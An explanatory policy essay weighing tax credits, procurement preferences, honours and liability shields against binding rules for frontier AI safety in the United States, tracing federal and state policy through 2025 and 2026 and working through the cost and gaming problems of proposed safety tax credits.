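# Incentives or mandates for AI safety: can rewards do the work of binding rules?

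## What the dispute is about, and how US policy turned in 2025

A government can reward AI companies for taking more care over safety, or it can require them to do so. Rewards include tax credits, public contracts, protection from certain lawsuits, prizes and official honours. A requirement is a legal duty, with a penalty for companies that ignore it.

The choice between rewards and binding rules became an active dispute in the United States in 2025, when the federal government withdrew the safety duties it had placed on AI developers and began to oppose the states that were writing their own. This gave people who worried about advanced AI a practical reason to ask whether rewards alone could be enough. The question mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Binding federal rules have been under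 discussion again since the congressional elections of November 2026, so anyone who defends rewards now has to compare them with rules that might pass.

### Rewards, duties and promises

An incentive, or reward, is a benefit that a developer receives for taking a safety measure and may turn down without penalty. Government purchasing is the clearest example in AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that agencies contract only with developers of large language models who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A developer that refuses the condition loses only the contract. This condition has little to do with safety, but a safety condition would work the same way, as would the tax credits for safety spending that some authors propose.

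A mandate is a legal duty to take a safety measure, with a penalty for failing to do so. President Joe Biden created one in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reports that he used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over private industry for national defence, to make developers of potentially dangerous models share their safety test results with the government. *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), by the law firm Covington, adds that the duty was ongoing and covered even companies that had only shown an intent to develop such models. Covington expected most AI systems to fall outside the duty, though agencies could widen its scope.

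A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no guaranteed reward for keeping it and no set legal penalty for breaking it. Twenty leading AI companies made one in May 2024, called the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine sets of terms for frontier AI and places the Seoul text among the two lightest.

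A company is free to refuse both pledges and incentives, but a pledge carries no reward for keeping it. If a company has promised to run a test and is now late with a product, nobody will pay it for running the test or fine it for skipping it, so the promise gives it no new reason to run the test except to avoid embarrassment. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to follow through on "soft law", meaning voluntary frameworks and codes of conduct.

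The risk of embarrassment gives companies some reason to keep a voluntary pledge, and a pledge can also acquire legal weight. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm would have little reason to give this advice if companies could always break their promises without consequences. But any consequences come from some other law or from public opinion, and a company cannot know in advance how severe they will be.

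The line between a lost reward and a penalty is less clear than the definitions suggest. A developer with a few government customers can easily absorb the loss of a contract, but to one that has built its business around the Pentagon, the same decision would feel close to a fine.

### Why developers may spend too little on safety

The case for doing anything at all rests on a mismatch between who pays for safety and who benefits from it. Suppose that a safety measure costs the developer *c* and lowers by *q* the probability of an accident that would do total harm *H*. The developer bears only a share *s* of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business. Testing also takes time, and the delay costs it *d* in ground lost to rivals. Left alone, a developer that looks only to its own profit takes the measure when

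$$s \cdot q \cdot H \ge c + d$$

whereas the public, if it does not care which company is ahead, gains whenever *qH* is greater than *c*.

Some invented numbers show how wide the gap can be. In this example, an accident would do $1 billion of damage, roughly the economic threshold for a catastrophe in the current US state bills in the CSIS comparison. A measure that costs $10 million and lowers the probability of the accident by three percentage points prevents $30 million of expected harm, leaving the public $20 million better off. If the developer would bear a fifth of the harm, the measure is worth only $6 million to it, $4 million less than it costs, so the developer declines. If the lost lead costs the developer another $15 million, the shortfall grows to $19 million, mostly because of the race.

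Much therefore depends on whether a lost lead hurts anyone besides the company. The country loses little when one American developer loses customers to another, but the Trump administration counts a lead lost to a Chinese rival as a national loss. On that view, part of *d* is also a loss to the public, and some safety measures that look worthwhile in the simple calculation would no longer look worthwhile. A good deal of the argument over AI regulation is a disagreement about *d*, though the participants rarely put it that way.

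The share *s* is also hard to pin down. CSIS describes Mythos, a model that Anthropic released on restricted terms in April 2026 and that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems by itself. A criminal with such a tool would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with Anthropic, which illustrates the mismatch. Yet Anthropic restricted the release. Developers have some reasons of their own to be careful, and "undersupplied" safety is less than the public would want but can still be a fair amount.

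Distrust makes matters worse. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that outsiders cannot easily check a company's safety claims, and that suspicion between competitors can drive them to cut corners. He thinks they already do. A developer willing to pay for a month of testing if its rivals did the same might skip it because it cannot tell whether they are testing.

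This leaves open which instrument to use. A government can close the gap by paying developers to adopt the measure, fining them for omitting it, or making them legally liable for a larger share of the harm.

### The federal turn, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. According to CIO Dive, he called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. The revocation also ended a process that could have led to further duties. The White House text of the Biden order directed officials to work a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risk into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, then take steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

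Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told agencies to review everything they had done under the Biden order, suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with this policy, and produce an action plan within 180 days.

The states were the remaining obstacle. Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. In mid-2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

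The AI Action Plan followed on July 23. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* described it as another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. This time, agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they awarded AI-related funds. The plan also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to ensure they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". But it also recommended a research programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and robustness against attack, along with federal testbeds and evaluations. That research could make safety cheaper for everyone, but it gives a developer no financial reason to test its own model for another month.

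California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in the second half of 2025. On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. The White House also lobbied state by state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate on February 12, 2026 that a Republican member's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent.

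On March 20, 2026, the administration published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft statement that federal regulation already overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the order, the framework and the draft agency statement are not statutes. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that a president cannot abolish state laws by himself. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker one while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still pending.

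By then, Mythos had led the administration to question its position. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, instead let developers choose whether to submit models for review. In September, the White House added a voluntary accord with leading AI companies.

Congress, meanwhile, was moving towards its own binding rules, combined with preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bind developers of the largest models. State politicians of both parties resisted a freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia,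 who wrote the failed Utah bill, at a December panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 in the elections of November 3, 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The question covers worries about electricity bills as well as rogue models, so the result is weak evidence of demand for safety rules in particular. The proposals now in circulation are nonetheless very different from the policy of 2025. They include compulsory audits and incident reports, a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a dangerous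 model, a duty to keep a working shutdown switch, and a ban on superintelligence. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws.

By early December, this had produced no binding federal safety law for frontier models. The new Congress sits from January 2027, but Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate at full attendance, so even a united Democratic party would need a good number of Republicans. The administration is still pursuing voluntary terms. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met the accord's signatories on December 3 to set dates for carrying it out.

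### Who thinks rewards are enough

Few authors defend the claim that rewards alone are sufficient, meaning that a government could offer benefits, impose no safety duty on developers who decline them, and still get adequate safety. The federal government has offered few incentives since 2025, even though the Trump administration looks like a natural supporter of this approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported the vice president's praise for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration has mostly done this by asking companies to cooperate. A developer that submits a model under the June order, for example, earns goodwill and perhaps some useful test results.

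Preemption is flawed as an incentive for safety because it frees every developer from state law, including those that do nothing about safety. To work as a reward, the relief would have to go only to companies that had taken the safety measure being encouraged. Preemption may well be valuable as a bargaining chip in Congress, since the industry badly wants a single national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

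A more common view is that voluntary terms and rewards are what can be achieved now, and that they prepare the way for later rules. Liu supports this view with two precedents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework began as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016 federal inspectors general began using its terms to audit agencies, and in 2017 the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, with their technology budgets at stake. The framework then spread to contractors. The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also started as a voluntary code, in 2012, and Barack Obama openly intended to turn it into law. A draft bill appeared in 2015, but both industry and privacy advocates attacked it, and nobody in Congress would sponsor it.

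Liu's explanation is that the government controlled funding in the cybersecurity case but had no such hold over Facebook or Google in the privacy case. Because the government is a large buyer of AI, she expects the cybersecurity route to be open again. This seems only half convincing. The framework became compulsory for bodies that the executive branch already controlled, and Liu notes that it remains voluntary for private critical infrastructure. A frontier developer with a huge commercial business may look more like Facebook in 2012 than like a federal agency in 2017. Her argument also tends to conflate soft law with rewards, although a threat to their budgets, not a pledge, made the agencies comply.

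OpenAI has taken a similar position on the order in which measures should come. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* quotes the company calling the June order "an important step forward" and asking the government to build on it. The article also suggests a commercial motive, since compulsory review would favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper Chinese competitors.

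The remaining position is that rewards help, but only alongside requirements. Brundage comes closest to this view. He prefers a federal law that fines developers for violating specific safety and security standards, with procurement rules, insurance premiums and investors' checks reinforcing it. He likes the overlap because a company that does not fear a lawsuit may still care about its premiums. He accepts that someone could share his general scheme but prefer government rewards to penalties. Many of the bills before the new Congress also lean towards requirements, with less attention to rewards. Senator Mark Warner's bill on data centres is a rare one that combines the two. It would require operators to disclose their energy and water use, and would make their tax benefits depend on efficiency standards.

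The view that market pressure and existing liability law suffice without any new policy is often confused with support for rewards. Both camps oppose mandates, but they disagree about the mismatch described above. Supporters of a tax credit for safety concede that developers will otherwise do too little, while those who trust the market think customers and courts already make the developer's share of the harm large enough. The Action Plan's review of liability theories is hard to reconcile with this trust in the market, since weaker liability makes that share smaller. Supporters of the plan don't necessarily want Congress to stay out, either. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the plan and still asks for a national policy framework. Bills that would let victims of AI-enabled hacking sue developers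 are also new policy, but they rely on penalties.

### Cost, refusal and dependence on penalties

Cost is an obstacle to replacing rules with rewards. A reward must cover the developer's shortfall, which was $19 million in the invented example, and the race can push that figure up quickly. The public also pays for some activity that would have happened anyway. Economists call the share that would not have happened without the reward its additionality. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let a federal centre test models before release, so a tax credit for granting that access would at first mostly pay them for something they already do.

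Developers can also decline an incentive, and money does not always persuade them. If nine companies accept but the tenth, which is the most reckless or the furthest ahead, refuses, average safety may improve while the worst risk stays the same. The risk of a catastrophic accident depends mainly on that tenth company.

Some rewards have value only because a penalty exists, or because developers believe a penalty or law will come if they do not act. According to Liu, Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah give companies that follow recognised security standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The defence would be worthless if nobody could sue. A cash payment seems to avoid this weakness, since a dollar is worth the same with or without a regulator, but the amount a developer will accept may depend a great deal on what it expects to happen if it refuses.

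## Proposals to pay for safety, and what they would cost

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has made the most detailed public case for rewards. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a set of benefits for developers and their customers, and argues that these would be worth having whatever else Congress does. Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen worked out the tax side in a law review article. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a technology advocacy group, had already lobbied for a simpler tax credit in March 2025.

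### The case for "catalytic regulation"

Arbel would use the tax code to subsidise safety research, and would give customers a credit for buying AI services that had passed a safety certification. He gives the example of 10 percent off the price of each token, the unit of text by which developers bill. Companies that showed leadership on safety could join an "AI Safety Charter", which would give them priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data. He also proposes honours, including a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year and a public leaderboard of safety achievements.

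His argument starts from politics. In April 2026 he saw little organised appetite in Washington for mandates and strong industry pressure against them, whereas a senator could vote for a tax credit without having to defend restrictions on American companies. That was a fair reading at the time, but the mood had changed by September, when warnings from AI researchers set off a debate over how far the public could trust AI companies to regulate themselves (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, 2026). A tax credit, like a mandate, needs an act of Congress. No bill offering tax incentives tied to independent security audits of AI models had got beyond the proposal stage by September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting question *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact* (2025). Medals and purchasing preferences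 are easier, since the executive branch can do much of that on its own.

The argument about learning is stronger. Arbel points out that even a Congress eager to legislate would struggle to decide what to require. Some practices already look sensible, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses). But scores on many safety benchmarks mostly reflect a model's general capability, so a developer can pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. Paying for research now would produce better tests, which regulators and courts could use later. In negligence law, a practice that leading companies follow can help define "reasonable care", so a company that skips it runs a greater risk of being held liable.

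This supports the research credit but weakens the case for the customer credit, because whoever certifies the products needs good tests as much as a regulator does. Arbel suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. But if a government could write those requirements for a tax credit, it could also write them into law.

He also hopes that rewards would change how people inside the companies behave when nobody is checking. Regulators cannot see most of what happens in an AI laboratory, so much depends on whether the engineers care about safety. His examples include Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required belts in new cars, and the nuclear industry, which set up its own safety body after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Neither example is strong evidence for rewards. Volvo acted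 without one, and the nuclear operators acted just after a reactor had partly melted down, in an industry that already needed federal licences. Companies can evidently build a safety culture before a specific rule forces them to, but it is unclear whether a tax credit would produce one.

He cites two figures for honours. An analysis for the National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that the Baldrige Award, a national quality prize with no cash attached, yielded benefits about 820 times its costs. That ratio is high enough that its inputs should be checked. Worksites in a federal recognition programme for workplace safety have injury rates about half their industry averages, but this may mostly reflect who joins, since sites that were already safe are the most likely to apply.

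Finally, Arbel claims that rewards have little downside because they are cheap and compatible with every other policy. The customer credit may not be cheap, since every $1 billion of eligible subscriptions would cost the Treasury $100 million, much of it for services that customers would have bought anyway. If all the leading models passed certification, none would have a price advantage over the others, and the credit would only subsidise the use of AI. Arbel cites US credits for energy-efficient products as a precedent, but Congress ended many of its clean-energy credits ahead of schedule in the 2025 budget law.

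Rewards also strengthen whoever receives them, which matters in a race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) models competing developers and finds that subsidising a much more safety-conscious one often improves safety, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often be harmful. The model covers general support for a developer. A credit for safety research alone should speed the recipient up less, but a large government contract could well cause the harm found in the model.

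Arbel concedes that positive incentives alone "may not ensure that all market participants adopt high safety standards", and he presents them as groundwork for later regulation. He has also argued for giving the government the power to pause AI, according to *Yonathan Arbel*, AI Frontiers' page on his essays.

### Two versions of a tax credit

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel claim that AI laboratories spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on more powerful systems for every dollar they spend on safety. They favor a tax credit because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research (work that makes models more powerful) unprofitable, so American companies need not lose ground to Chinese ones. Their proposal combines the research credit, the customer credit, and a provision to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public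 safety research.

Taking money back is a penalty, so the scheme does not rely only on rewards. An earlier draft was more explicit about penalties. Its abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), includes "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance". Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes surcharges for creating preventable risks, such as deploying a system that does foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure.

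Recapturing the safety credit would penalize only developers that had claimed it, unless the government could also reclaim ordinary research credits. The threat of recapture might even discourage a developer that expected trouble from claiming the safety credit. A surcharge would apply to every developer, including those that had declined the credit, and in that respect would work like a mandate.

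Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with sensitive parts removed, and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy covering matters such as how it assesses risks and responds to incidents. The credit would carry no penalty and would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

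Both papers use OpenAI as a cautionary example. The company promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on controlling very powerful AI, but according to Arbel, the team ended up with 1 or 2 percent. He concludes that companies like OpenAI have plenty of money and that the problem is how they spend each additional dollar.

ARI planned to press Republicans to include its tax credit in the 2025 budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The effort evidently failed, since the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) lists four research credits in the tax code, none for AI safety. The bill did restore the immediate deduction of research costs, which helps AI developers but covers their capability research on the same terms as their safety research.

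Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has since moved towards requirements. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, calls for binding federal safety standards, government examiners, penalties for non-compliance and emergency orders to halt a dangerous model. Iskandar Haykel, one of the blueprint's two authors, had earlier written the group's longer explanation of the tax credit. ARI may still support the credit, but it no longer relies mainly on it to improve safety.

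### What an added dollar of safety costs

Suppose a laboratory spent $100 million on safety last year and spends $150 million this year. Without the credit, it would have spent $140 million, perhaps because its models had become more dangerous and its customers more nervous. The credit therefore added only $10 million.

If the government pays 25 percent on the increase of $50 million, the credit costs $12.5 million, or $1.25 for each dollar truly added. If it pays 25 percent on the whole $150 million, the credit costs $37.5 million, or $3.75 for each added dollar. In general, with a credit rate *τ*, spending *B* that earns the credit, actual spending *S*, and spending *N* that would have happened anyway,

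$$\text{public cost per added dollar} = \frac{\tau B}{S-N}$$

The credit's cost per additional dollar of spending is the credit rate divided by the share of spending that is additional. On the narrower base, $10 million of the $50 million is additional, or 20 percent, so the cost is 0.25 divided by 0.2, or $1.25. On the wider base, the additional share is under 7 percent.

ARI's memo requires a developer to increase its spending to get the credit, but doesn't specify whether the credit then applies to all qualifying spending or only to the increase. Haykel's example in *AI Security Tax Incentives* suggests the first reading, which is more expensive. He applies the 25 percent rate to all $40 million of a hypothetical developer's qualifying spending, which gives $10 million. He then describes that $10 million as income that becomes exempt from tax, which is a much smaller benefit. A $10 million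 credit cuts the tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21 percent corporate tax saves only $2.1 million. Ambiguities like these are normal in an early proposal, but here they change the cost by a factor of several.

The assumption that the laboratory adds only $10 million may be too pessimistic. The Congressional Research Service reviews estimates of how strongly corporate research responds to its cost. Earlier studies found that a 1 percent fall in cost raises research by about 1 percent, while recent ones found an increase of 2 to 4 percent. A 25 percent credit on all spending lowers the cost by roughly a quarter. A laboratory that would otherwise have spent $140 million should then add $35 million on the earlier estimates, at a public cost of $1.25 per added dollar, or $140 million at the top of the recent range, at 50 cents per added dollar. The hypothetical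 laboratory adds about 7 percent, so it is less than a third as responsive as even the earlier studies suggest.

Nobody knows whether safety research at a frontier developer behaves like ordinary corporate research. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so part of the money might raise their pay rather than fund more research. The developer may also care less about the price of computing power than about what else it could train. Both are reasons to prefer the lower estimates.

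Even an accurate estimate of the cost per added dollar of research would not settle whether the credit is worthwhile. When the government pays for research that would have happened anyway, it moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, which costs the budget money but uses no additional scientists or chips. The added research might also be worth far more than it costs. If an accident would do $1 billion of damage, a $12.5 million credit breaks even if the added research lowers the accident's probability by 1.25 percentage points. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, a reduction of 0.00125 percentage points is enough, but that is too small to measure.

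Cost estimates are more useful for comparing ways of spending the money. In the example, a tax credit that costs the government $12.5 million adds $10 million of safety research, whereas spending the same amount directly could fund $12.5 million of it. Haykel would presumably answer that the leading developers have the expertise and the best access to the newest models. That is a good reason for the companies to do the work, but it would also justify giving them grants for specific research. Official tables of tax breaks don't show which option is better. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* uses the legal definition, which counts "revenue losses", and the loss is the same whether or not the research produced any new knowledge.

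### Moving baselines and companies without profits

ARI requires spending to exceed the previous year's so that taxpayers fund new work. The trouble is that each dollar a laboratory spends this year raises the bar for next year. Suppose that it spent $100 million last year and plans to spend $500 million over the next four. The credit it earns depends heavily on the timing:

| Yearly safety spending, $ million | 25% credit on the increase only, $ million | 25% credit on all spending in years when it rises, $ million |
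|---|---:|---:|
| 110, 120, 130, 140 | 10 | 125 |
| 125, 125, 125, 125 | 6.25 | 31.25 |
| 150, 100, 150, 100 | 25 | 75 |

If only the increase counts, the laboratory earns two and a half times as much by alternately raising and cutting its spending as by growing it steadily. It would struggle to hire and dismiss its safety team in alternate years, but it could concentrate its large purchases of computing time in those years. If all spending counts, steady growth pays well, but a laboratory that holds its spending at a high level gets nothing after the first year. It would then have a reason to spend less this year so that it could beat its own figure next year, even if it had just discovered a dangerous flaw.

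Congress has struggled with the same problem in the ordinary research credit since 1981. The Congressional Research Service explains that under the simplified version, through which companies claim the most money, the credit is 14 percent of research spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents now, but it raises the threshold by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduces later credits by 7 cents in total. Allowing for the delay, the effective rate is about 8 percent. The researchers conclude that this complicated design targets additional research no better than a flat credit would. The credit will cost an estimated $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

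A non-refundable credit would also be less useful to a company with no profits, because it can only reduce a tax bill. Google could use a new credit at once, but a loss-making rival might wait for years. The immediate deduction of research costs makes a wait more likely, since it lowers taxable income. Companies can carry unused research credits forward for up to 20 years, but the delay makes them worth less. If a laboratory first owed tax in ten years and discounted future money at 15 percent a year, a $12.5 million credit would be worth about $3.1 million to it today. The existing research credit has an exception that lets small companies use it against payroll tax, but only if their yearly receipts are $5 million or less, a limit too low to help a frontier developer.

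Haykel acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays cash to companies that owe no tax, or transferable, so that they can sell it to companies that do. Either change would fix the problem but cost the government more. A deduction would be cheaper but weaker. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a forum post, outlines an extra deduction of 50 percent of a safety researcher's salary. At a 21 percent tax rate, this would save a profitable company 10.5 cents per dollar of salary but have no immediate value to an unprofitable one. Its author concluded that the idea had more problems than benefits so far.

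Making the credit refundable would not help with delay, which may be the largest cost of safety. The hypothetical $10 million safety measure in the previous section left the developer $4 million short, or $19 million short if it also lost ground to rivals. A 25 percent credit pays $2.5 million in either case, because a tax authority can count salaries but not the losses from a month's delay. Tax credits therefore suit research that can run alongside product development, but do little to encourage a developer to hold a model back. Arbel counts it as an advantage that credits do not slow development, and he is right about research, but sometimes a developer needs to slow down for safety.

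### The orphan-drug comparison

Arbel's main precedent is the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat diseases so rare that companies expect too few customers to make a profit. Regulators approved hundreds of these drugs in the decades after the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies, like AI developers, already had money, and Arbel argues that the credit changed where they spent it.

The number of approvals does not show how many the credit caused, because some drugs would have arrived anyway as the science advanced. The Act also gave makers of orphan drugs seven years of market exclusivity, which may be worth more than the credit for a successful drug. To measure the credit's own effect, a researcher would have to compare the drugs that arrived with those that would have arrived without the credit but with exclusivity still in place.

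Members of Congress have tried to narrow the credit where it seems least likely to lead to extra research. A 2021 House proposal would have denied it to any drug already approved for another use. *What happened with the Orphan Drug Tax Credit* (2021), from the biotechnology trade association BIO, called this an "unwelcome surprise" that would harm research on rare diseases. Testing an old drug on a new disease costs money and may help patients, but the drug's maker already has a product and a lot of data, so it is more likely to run the trial without the credit. Eyal-Cohen also seems to have doubts about how generous the benefits are. Her curriculum vitae, under the name Eyal (2026), lists an unfinished paper called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall".

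The comparison has a more basic weakness, which is that AI safety has no set of required tests like those for drugs. *Tax credit for orphan drug research*, a page from the White House budget office, describes the credit as 25 percent of the cost of clinical testing that the Food and Drug Administration requires. Drug companies cannot sell the product without passing those tests, so the regulator has already defined the work that earns the credit. Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recognise this difference and would start with broad but verifiable categories of spending, then refine them, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work. That is a reasonable way to begin, but their best precedent for an incentive depends on a mandate.

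Another benefit for orphan drugs illustrates how costs can spread. Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, must negotiate prices for some of the drugs on which it spends most, as KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) explains. The 2025 budget law widened an exemption for orphan drugs. Roy and S K reported for Reuters that the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $8.8 billion over ten years. The estimate had nearly doubled because the office now included high-spending cancer medicines such as Keytruda. It would be $6.7 billion if officials treated some formulations as separate drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*. The exemption is separate from the tax credit, so these figures don't show what the credit costs or achieves. But they suggest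 that a benefit for neglected diseases can easily reach some very profitable products, and that a budget estimate can depend heavily on how officials define a drug.

### When capability work becomes "safety"

Qualifying research would be even harder to define in AI. ARI lists eight areas, including alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) and protection against attack, but also data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration". Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment research, but it is also what customers pay for. A company seeking the tax benefit could probably stretch "human-AI collaboration" to cover much of a chatbot's design.

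Suppose the laboratory that spent $100 million on safety last year does the same work this year but relabels $40 million of existing product research as safety research. A 25 percent credit on the increase would pay it $10 million, and the same credit on the total would pay it $35 million. Either way, the public would get no additional safety, but official statistics would show safety research growing by 40 percent.

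Arbel says the most serious objection to research subsidies is that safety is hard to separate from general capability. Part of his reply is a system he designed with Eyal-Cohen, in which companies attest to their spending and auditors check it. A summary of the earlier draft on his website, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), mentions detailed documentation, emerging industry benchmarks and the experience of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in judging research claims. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI work and may need retraining or outside help.

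Good auditors would catch the cruder cases. They could confirm that an engineer worked on a project and that the project fits a category, which is roughly what the IRS does for other research. They would find it much harder to establish that the company would not have done the project anyway, so an honest claim can still lead to no additional safety work.

Arbel also replies that developers already have all the reason they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies, especially at a risk to their reputation. But a company can relabel its existing work as safety work without diverting anything. It only has to change the description on a tax form to get 25 cents on the dollar. The risk to its reputation depends on someone finding out, and corporate tax returns are confidential.

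ARI's requirement to publish would let outside researchers judge whether the results have much to do with safety. But it also makes the credit less attractive to a developer that wants to keep a discovery from its rivals. Arbel would ease that conflict with patents on safety techniques, which developers would have to license to competitors at modest royalties.

He thinks honours are harder to manipulate, since a laboratory cannot reliably fake the results needed to top a public leaderboard. This is hard to reconcile with his own warning about benchmarks. If scores on safety tests mostly track capability, the company with the strongest model could top the safety leaderboard without doing any unusual safety work. A panel of experts that awards three medals a year would be more likely to distinguish safety work from capability, though it could assess only a few candidates.

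Congress could also limit the credit to spending that is hard to disguise, such as fees for independent audits, because an auditor's invoice is easier to verify than the purpose of an engineer's work. But a credit for running known tests would lose much of the research credit's appeal, since it would not reward companies for inventing better ones.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Shielding developers from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard is a large reward that costs the government nothing. People harmed by an accident bear the cost instead.

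Suppose an accident has a 6 percent chance of happening and would cause $1 billion in damage, a fifth of which the developer would pay for, entirely through lawsuits. The developer's expected legal bill is $12 million. The $10 million safety measure from the earlier example would cut the risk to 3 percent and save the developer only $6 million, so it doesn't adopt the measure. If adopting the measure brings complete immunity, the developer saves the whole $12 million and adopts it. The risk halves and the Treasury pays nothing, which looks like a good result.

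However, the remaining victims lose compensation with an expected value of $6 million, and the developer loses its financial reason to reduce the risk further. Another measure that cost $1 million and lowered the risk by two percentage points would save a developer without immunity $4 million, but would save an immune one nothing. The policy's success then depends on whether the government has listed the right measures, which is a problem if, as Arbel argues, nobody yet knows what a good list would contain. He leaves immunity out of his own proposals, and he hopes that good practice will come to define "reasonable care", which can happen only if courts can still hear negligence claims.

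Developers have shown some interest in this kind of protection. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for something much smaller, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked towards voluntary standards.

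Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the government should not give the laboratories a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", and that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold creators liable for what they build. He repeated the point on CNBC on September 21. Pringle reports that he said the government would not become a "liability shield" and that the companies could slow down whenever they liked.

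Bessent's description seems unfair to Amodei, who asked for much less than a general exemption. Bessent's testimony also has no legal force, since Congress and the states write liability law. Still, his position was notable because the administration had ordered a review of "unduly" burdensome liability theories only 14 months earlier.

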